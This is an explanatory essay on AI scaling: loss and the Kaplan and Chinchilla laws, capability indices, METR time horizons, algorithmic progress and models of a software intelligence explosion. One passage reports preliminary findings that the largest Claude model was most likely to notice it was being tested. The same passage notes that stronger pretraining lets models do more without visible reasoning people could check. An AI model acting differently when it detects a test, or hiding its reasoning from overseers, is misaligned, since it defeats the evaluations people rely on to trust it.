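A language model is a network that predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its size is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts. Developers usually score a model by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one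 that always gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69.

### The scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

In the scaling law L = (C₀/C)^0.05, L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times.

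Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model with 5.5 times as many parameters on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used roughly the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text, and it did better on most tests.

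The Chinchilla paper also gave a fuller formula:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because nobody can always predict what a writer will write next. The second term is the loss from the model being too small, and the third is the loss from training on too little text. The fitted constants are about 1.69 for E, 406 for A and 411 for B.

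For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between size and text, would lower the loss by only 4%, to 1.86. But the part above E, which is 1.69, would fall by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175. No amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because half of 1.94 is below 1.69.

### Poor returns or excellent ones?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scaling laws describe very poor returns. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute needed then rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but they usually have powers of three or less in mind. Ord also points out that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2,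 and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. People would expect 70 times the resources to visibly improve almost any activity. He told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that halving the error again would take a million times more compute, and that the halving after that would probably be out of reach.

Some of this pessimism comes from counting loss that no model could remove. Ord notes that the Chinchilla curve bends, so loss falls even more slowly than Kaplan's formula predicts, but an irreducible loss term, E, produces this kind of bend. In the Chinchilla formula, halving the loss above E takes about 100 times the compute, rather than a million times. Returns still diminish, but far less steeply than a 20th power implies, though this depends on an estimate of E that nobody can check directly.

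The other reply to Ord is that small falls in loss have come with large gains in what models can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and publishes OpenAI's record of its progress in prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

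Lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability given to the right token from 37% to 47%. The gain compounds over a long text, so for a passage of 100 tokens, the later model gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times as high (e^23).

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a loss of 0.76 should be enough for new mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Scaling laws therefore let a developer forecast a model's loss before training it, but not its abilities. OpenAI's record doesn't give a new exponent either, because the company plotted loss against dates. Raschka would still like to see it plotted against compute.

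Ord accepts part of the reply. He thinks progress has been impressive over time but not per unit of resources, and that the effects on the world may scale much better than the technical measures do. Early enthusiasts such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, saw that a company could afford to spend thousands of times more, and that the result might be worth far more than it cost, even with poor returns as measured by loss.

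### What a larger model scores on tests

Task scores come closer to what people want from a model than loss does. Thompson and colleagues found that chess ratings rise by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in compute. For language models, Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a capabilities index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

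The index includes some families of models that differ mainly in size. The Chinese company Alibaba released six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, for example:

| Parameters (billions) | Index score | Points gained per doubling in size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.3 | – |
| 1.5 | 102.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 107.2 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 112.7 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 116.1 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 119.2 | 2.6 |

Each doubling added fewer points than the one before, so the returns on this index are worse than logarithmic. The individual scores are uncertain by several points or more, but Meta's Llama 3.1 models show the same pattern. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added about 10 points, and going from 70 to 405 billion added 3.5. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so going from 3 to 32 billion parameters in the Qwen family added about as many points as the best models gain in ten months.

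A point on the index may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as a thermometer does, so a small rise in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or vice versa. If he is right, the shrinking numbers in the table don't prove that returns in ability are diminishing. They do show that each further point takes more compute.

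### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's measure uses a more natural unit, time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR records how long skilled people take on each of a set of tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half.

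The first paper on this method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

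Measured this way, the returns look excellent. Doubling every 3.6 months means task length grows tenfold each year. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute grew about fourfold a year, so a fourfold increase in compute has accompanied a roughly tenfold increase in task length. This comparison attributes the whole gain to compute, although algorithms and other things also improved over the same period.

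A simple model suggests why the length of tasks AI agents can complete can grow so fast while loss falls only slightly. In one of the posts listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Halving that chance doubles the horizon, as in the formula that Sinha and colleagues used for tasks with many steps. In this model, the horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes.

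The trend in horizons is more reliable than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis of the earlier tasks, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons in 2024 and early 2025 may have come from models moving through this easier range, but that can't explain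 growth beyond it.

A larger problem is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most work. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and the people who set the times were new to the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use on their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap shows that a 27-hour horizon doesn't measure how much work a company can hand over to AI, though the tasks differ too much for it to show that METR's measurements are wrong.

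METR has started to test judgment too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large collection of text. Developers now also use compute for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, often with answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also use it at run time, when a model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Test scores reflect all three uses of compute, whereas loss reflects only pretraining.

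*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that capability can rise while loss barely changes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that Kaplan found large gains on Epoch AI's index from large-scale reinforcement learning, with almost no change in loss. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

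Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, while its score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period, which may distort the comparison, and Ord suspects the shape of the loss curve is an artifact of measurement. But a 27-point gain is too large to come from pretraining that hardly improved.

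Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves with data since 2023 and found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The best fit was a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

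The speed-up may also have been a one-time step for each company. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that neither doubled twice. This would happen if each company began large-scale RL at a different time. The explanation is plausible, but the data points are few and noisy. If it is right, RL made progress faster but did not make it keep accelerating.

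### Do the recent gains depend on run-time spending?

The distinction between RL and longer reasoning matters because a company pays for training once but pays for reasoning with every answer. If it spends an extra $1 billion on training and the model then gives 100 billion answers, the extra training adds one cent to the cost of each answer. If the model has to reason ten times as long, every answer costs about ten times as much.

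Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that RL scales surprisingly poorly and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. When answer length stays the same, he finds some improvement, but not enough to drive AI progress. He had already noted that OpenAI's chart for o1, its first large reasoning model, showed accuracy rising in a straight line only because the compute axis was logarithmic. He also gives the example of a preview version of o3, which wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his 10-year-old child could do in minutes and that a person hired online could have solved for less than $5.

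The evidence from 2025 at first seemed to support him, because progress sped up without any very large jump. Horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 before. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments that much larger RL runs would bring very fast progress, perhaps 8-hour horizons by August.

Progress has not slowed so far, although Ord expected progress from added compute to slow, partly because pretraining had stalled. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 7.4 points in the six months to June 2026, slightly above the usual rate, and METR's doubling time has fallen further, to about 110 days. Pretraining did not stay stalled. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026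 than before.

But this doesn't refute Ord's view of RL. If pretraining began to contribute much more in 2026 while the index kept rising at about the same rate, another source of progress may have begun to contribute less. Techkoll describes a related suggestion from METR researchers that models differ in how effectively they use extra output tokens, and that the balance between this skill and pretraining has shifted over time. Both explanations are guesses. The index may also fail to capture what better pretraining adds.

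OpenAI's "Pro" models give a cleaner test of run-time compute, because they use more of it on each answer than the standard versions of the same models. On Epoch AI's index, the Pro versions of o3 and GPT-5 scored less than half a point higher than the standard versions, those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 about two points higher, and that of GPT-5.5 three points higher. Each gap is within the margin of error, though the Pro version scored higher in all five cases. Even three points is less than the best models gain in three months, so reasoning beyond the standard amount explains little of the recent rise. But standard models already reason at length, so the test doesn't show how well they would do if they reasoned only briefly.

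The cost of running a model at a given level of ability also tends to fall. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 141 in August 2025, almost as much as the full o1 had scored eight months earlier. If small models keep catching up at this rate, abilities that need expensive reasoning today will soon be much cheaper, though the newest ones may still be expensive.

How much buyers will pay for run-time compute depends on the task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, but $100 to $1,000 is cheap for a result in mathematics. If an expert charges $100 an hour, a company could spend up to $2,700 on a model that reliably did a 27-hour task and still break even. Longer tasks therefore justify more reasoning. Run-time spending cannot keep growing faster than the value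 of the work, but it seems to have plenty of room to grow on difficult, valuable problems.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has a different limit, which is the company's total training budget. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on RL can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on its total spending, but once RL takes half, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

### What limits further scaling

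If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will be about 1,000 times larger in five years, and Kaplan's formula would then predict a 29% lower loss. Under the Chinchilla rule, using that compute well in pretraining would take about 32 times as much text, although developers already train on much of the internet. Money may run out before text does. A training run that cost $1 billion would cost $70 billion at 70 times the size and $4.9 trillion after another 70-fold increase, unless computing became much cheaper. Ord also lists electricity and the capacity of chip factories among the constraints that could stop scaling even while it is profitable. But he thinks more efficient methods might get around these constraints. People become generally intelligent without reading an internet's worth of text, so a better way of learning must be possible, and whoever finds one could run it on the data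 centers that companies have built for current methods.

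## How much do better algorithms add, and do they need more compute to work?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a fixed level of performance, such as a certain loss on a certain text, and comparing how much compute developers needed to reach it at different dates. If reaching that level took 100 units of compute in 2020 and 10 in 2022, algorithms became ten times as efficient in two years.

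Effective compute combines this gain with hardware growth by multiplying physical compute by the method's efficiency relative to a reference method. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a small AI company, matched the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting text with about 50 times less pretraining compute, for about $0.5 million. If that run counts as one unit of physical compute and DeepSeek's method is the reference, the run was worth about 50 units of effective compute. Magic then used ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, which makes 10 physical units and about 500 effective units.

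The figure of 500 assumes that Magic's method is still 50 times as efficient in a run ten times as large. Some methods keep the same advantage at every size, but others help much more in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls the second kind scale-dependent. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a mixture of experts (a design in which each token passes through only part of the network) might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

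### Why the transformer helps large models most

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted a scaling law to more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023. The law has methods improving steadily over time and does not include any effect of scale on how much those methods help. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Even so, growth in compute contributed more to the improvement in models than better methods did.

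Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They put the total gain implied by the earlier work at about 22,000-fold over the 11 years. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed without them. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature for less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than 100-fold, leaving a factor of at least 220 to explain.

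Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they trained models at several sizes. Before 2017, the leading design for language models was the LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer, which replaced it, gives the model direct access to every earlier token. They found that loss falls more steeply with compute for transformers than for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage grows as compute increases.

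Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls with compute, C, as C^−0.10 under an old method and C^−0.12 under a new one, and the two methods do equally well with one unit of compute. To match the new method at 1,000 units, the old one would need 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000 units, so the new method is about four times as efficient. At a million units, it is about 16 times as efficient. A small difference in the exponent can therefore make a very large difference to efficiency at the size of today's models.

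A plausible reason for the difference is that transformers make better use of long passages. In a 2020 study of scaling laws, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted about as well as transformers near the start of a passage but stopped improving within about 100 tokens. Transformers kept improving as the preceding text grew longer. A larger LSTM would therefore gain little from a long document.

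When they included gains that depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. This figure is extrapolated from small experiments, because LSTMs fell out of use before anyone had a reason to train one with 2023 levels of compute. But even if the total is inexact, the gain in small models was much smaller, at under 100-fold in 11 years, so the compute they needed halved no faster than every 20 months.

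Progress on small models can be faster when people focus on it. In a public contest that began in 2024, programmers train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on the same eight chips, and the record fell from 45 minutes to under three within a year. Part of that gain came from keeping the chips busier, which doesn't reduce the number of calculations, and the easiest improvements came first. Still, the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found may partly reflect how little effort researchers put into small models.

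### How should algorithms and compute share the credit?

When an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, there is often no single correct way to divide progress between algorithms and compute. Suppose a new method doubles efficiency in the largest run a company can afford today, but increases it eightfold in a run 100 times as large. Using the method in the larger run raises effective compute 800-fold. If we count the method first, it contributes a factor of 2 and the hardware 400, but if we count the hardware first, it contributes 100 and the method 8. Both divisions are correct because a factor of 4 appears only when the company has both the method and the larger run.

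Scale-dependence distorts measurements of algorithmic progress less over short periods. In Davidson's made-up example, a method's advantage grows by about 29% with each tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the method looks about 5.5 times as valuable after 11 years, but only 4% more valuable after three months. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, in which case scale-dependence has little effect on their figures. He would like them to publish the data needed to check this.

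In 2013 Yudkowsky ranked better design above more hardware and suspected that most of the improvement from *Australopithecus* to humans was algorithmic. The history of the transformer partly supports him. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, no company could have built today's models from LSTMs, because the computers would have cost too much. But the transformer would have been a modest improvement without the enormous growth in compute that followed it, so ranking the two inputs leaves out how much each depended on the other.

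Evidence from Anthropic is more favorable to Yudkowsky. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's data, chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. Some of these models were among the most capable available. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, so these models used less than about five times as much compute. If compute per model had grown fourfold each year, it would have risen 64-fold in three years.

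Kaplan, now at Anthropic, concludes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI ability over the past few years. He thinks a company could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 10^26 operations. But 机器之心 reports that he also calls compute possibly the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for generating training data. Counting only the operations in the final training run leaves out the compute used to find the algorithms.

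### OpenAI's loss starts to fall faster

The loss data that companies published in late 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to separate gains from better algorithms from gains from more compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and released the company's own figures as a first step. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's own software.

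Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, fitted the record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take about seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of four to ten times. Cotra and Denain's fit leaves out an unreleased model from November, which had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

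The acceleration looks so large partly because loss had fallen so slowly before. If compute grew fourfold a year and methods improved at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute would grow about 11-fold a year. Under the 2020 scaling law, that would lower a loss of 0.9 by about 0.10 in the first year. Loss actually fell at about a fifth of that rate before 2026 and about one and a half times that rate afterwards. The comparison is rough, because the 2020 law describes different text and OpenAI has not published an exponent for its code. But it suggests the slow years need explaining at least as much as the fast one.

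gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers one explanation for both. OpenAI, gw writes, was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model nicknamed Spud followed in about March 2026, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computers it could not exploit before. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another large training run. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks others should have to beat it.

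The other possibilities are that OpenAI found much better methods in 2026, that it trained much larger models, or that AI systems began to contribute heavily to the research. A sudden change of pace alone is not evidence that AI helped. nostalgebraist notes that nobody credited the 2024 speed-up in capability scores to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time.

The break could also be partly an artifact of the test. Recent models train on more code, so they might have improved more on OpenAI's code than on other text. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artifact but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

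These explanations predict different things about data that OpenAI has not published:

| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| New methods | Lower loss for the same compute, from methods that researchers first tested around the time of the break |
| Delayed research | Lower loss for the same compute, from methods tested in 2024 and 2025, and a slower fall once OpenAI has used up the backlog |
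| More compute | Much larger training runs, with about the loss that older methods would give at that size |
| Help from AI | Lower loss for the same compute, from methods that AI systems proposed or made practical |
| The choice of test | Little or no break on other kinds of text |

A plot of loss against training compute would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs. Separating the other causes would also require OpenAI to say when its researchers first got each method to work and how much AI systems contributed.

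Several causes probably acted together. If some of the delayed methods were scale-dependent, for example, they would have helped only when OpenAI trained a much larger model. The backlog seems the best supported explanation so far, because it also explains why loss fell so little before 2026. If it is right, the fall in loss will slow again once the backlog is gone, unless AI systems or new methods keep it going.

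### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reservations

Anthropic's record helps to test this because OpenAI's backlog would not affect it. An equally sharp break at Anthropic would suggest a cause common to both companies, such as better AI assistance. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. The table gives figures from 机器之心, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

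| Claude model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
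| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies used different test data, so their loss values are not comparable, but each company's trend is informative. Among Anthropic's released models, loss fell by about 0.02 a year until April 2026 and about 0.02 to 0.03 a year from then to Fable 5.2. The unreleased models improved faster, by about 0.05 a year, though over only three months. A line drawn from the released models to the unreleased ones would exaggerate the acceleration, because models are already some months old when a company releases them. In August, for example, Anthropic's unreleased model was well ahead of the one it had just launched.

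Anthropic's loss probably did fall faster in 2026, but the change was much smaller than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR reached a similar conclusion and noted that part of the difference may be because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before. This fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up, but it doesn't rule out a smaller cause that affected both companies.

Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has reservations about Pachocki's proposal to use it to limit AI development, mainly because it misses what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, and a score of 149. A minimum allowed loss set between those two values would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

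He also worries that companies could easily make their loss look worse without making the finished model less useful, for example by changing how they end a training run or by training partly on a different objective. Customers pay for what a model can do, not for its loss. In an extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

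His remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier. Among four Claude models that went through later training together, the ones with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behavior in automated tests. Scores ranged from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, 机器之心 reports, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. A drawback of stronger pretraining is that it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, where people could check it.

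### How much do models gain at the same loss?

Kaplan's examples show that ability can rise while loss stays the same, but not how much it usually rises. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for models that anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured how well each one's base model, the model before any later training, predicted text written after all of them had finished training. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss.

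At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (plausible range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code or other text. This is some evidence that OpenAI's choice of code did not cause the break in its record.

About half of the recent progress in open models therefore seems to have come after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This split is approximate because it is based on only nineteen models, and the newer ones tend to have both lower loss and better post-training, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The share also varies over time. For example, nearly all of OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to o3 came after pretraining.

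Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies. If it does, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the gains at fixed loss might come faster. They might also slow down if models have already made the easiest gains from learning to reason. These gains are not purely algorithmic, because reinforcement learning and long answers both use a lot of compute.

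### Do better algorithms make hardware more valuable?

A company that wants a model of fixed ability needs less hardware if it has a better algorithm. Magic needed about a fiftieth of DeepSeek's compute. But if the company wants the best possible model, a better algorithm may make extra hardware more useful.

A better algorithm changes the return on extra compute only if its efficiency gain varies with scale. If a method is twice as efficient at every size, ten times the compute lowers the removable loss by the same percentage as before. With the exponents used above, ten times the compute lowers the removable loss by 21% with the old method and by 24% with the new, scale-dependent one, so the new method makes extra hardware more valuable. Magic responded to its savings by training a model with ten times the compute. Similarly, animals in the simple model of brain evolution evolve larger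 brains when thinking takes fewer resources and returns diminish slowly.

The same dependence could slow algorithmic progress if compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed even though its training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against the view that extra research effort barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so this doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if it stopped.

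In small models, the compute needed halved no faster than every 20 months. Progress would probably be faster than that if companies had a fixed number of chips, because they would keep the very large computers they already have and could go on looking for methods that work well at that scale. But they would lose the extra benefit that existing methods bring as training runs grow. They might also find new methods more slowly, because a method that helps only in large runs is hard to recognize in small ones, and they could run few large experiments.

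## Can AI that does AI research keep the returns coming?

If AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement also enlarges the research workforce, much as better farming enlarged the population in Kremer's model. The best-studied version of this idea is a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps speeding itself up through better software alone, with the number of chips held fixed.

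Many people call the loop "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026) notes that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to keep progress accelerating. AI companies already have the weaker kind. Whether they get the stronger kind depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

### When does the loop speed up?

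The equation that economists use for human inventors, dA/dt = δR^λA^(1−β), also works here if A is the efficiency of AI software. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort, R, is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

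(dA/dt)/A = cA^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant, and the returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. The growth rate rises as the software improves if r is above 1, and falls if r is below 1.

When λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles once. Suppose r is 1. By the time AI researchers have doubled the total, there are twice as many of them. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so they finish it in the same time as the last. If r is above 1, the workforce more than doubles each time the work doubles, so each round is quicker. The threshold is 1, as it is for Yudkowsky's k.

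With λ at 1 and r at 1.2, β is 0.83 and the exponent in the growth formula is 0.17. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.17, or 1.12, so the next doubling takes 11% less time. The table shows how such differences add up if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 2.4 years |
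| 1.0 | the same | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years. This is physically impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come before then.

If λ is 1, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5 for chip density and about 1/3 for the whole American economy. Neither value is a good guide to AI software, because the figures include spending on equipment as well as on people. In a software-driven explosion only the labor would grow, so the relevant r would be lower.

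### Estimating r from the history of AI

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1 for vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, so only the last is entirely above 1.

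Counting papers misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, but researchers developed these for computer vision. If research in these neighboring fields grew more slowly, the true inputs rose less than Ho and Whitfill measured, and r is higher than they estimated.

Growing compute probably biases the estimates the other way. AI researchers use compute to test their ideas, and some methods, such as the transformer, bring most of their gains only in large training runs. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimates therefore depended on a growing stock of chips.

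Ho and Whitfill also estimated r with compute counted as a research input, using figures from after ChatGPT's release in 2022. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the training of language models became about three times as efficient each year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it takes up roughly two-thirds of research spending. With that weighting, the combined inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96.

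The same weighting matters more once AI supplies the labor. If compute stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%, which is a third of a doubling on a log scale. Every estimate of r must then be divided by three. Even the 1.9 for language models drops to about 0.6, which on this calculation is too low for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

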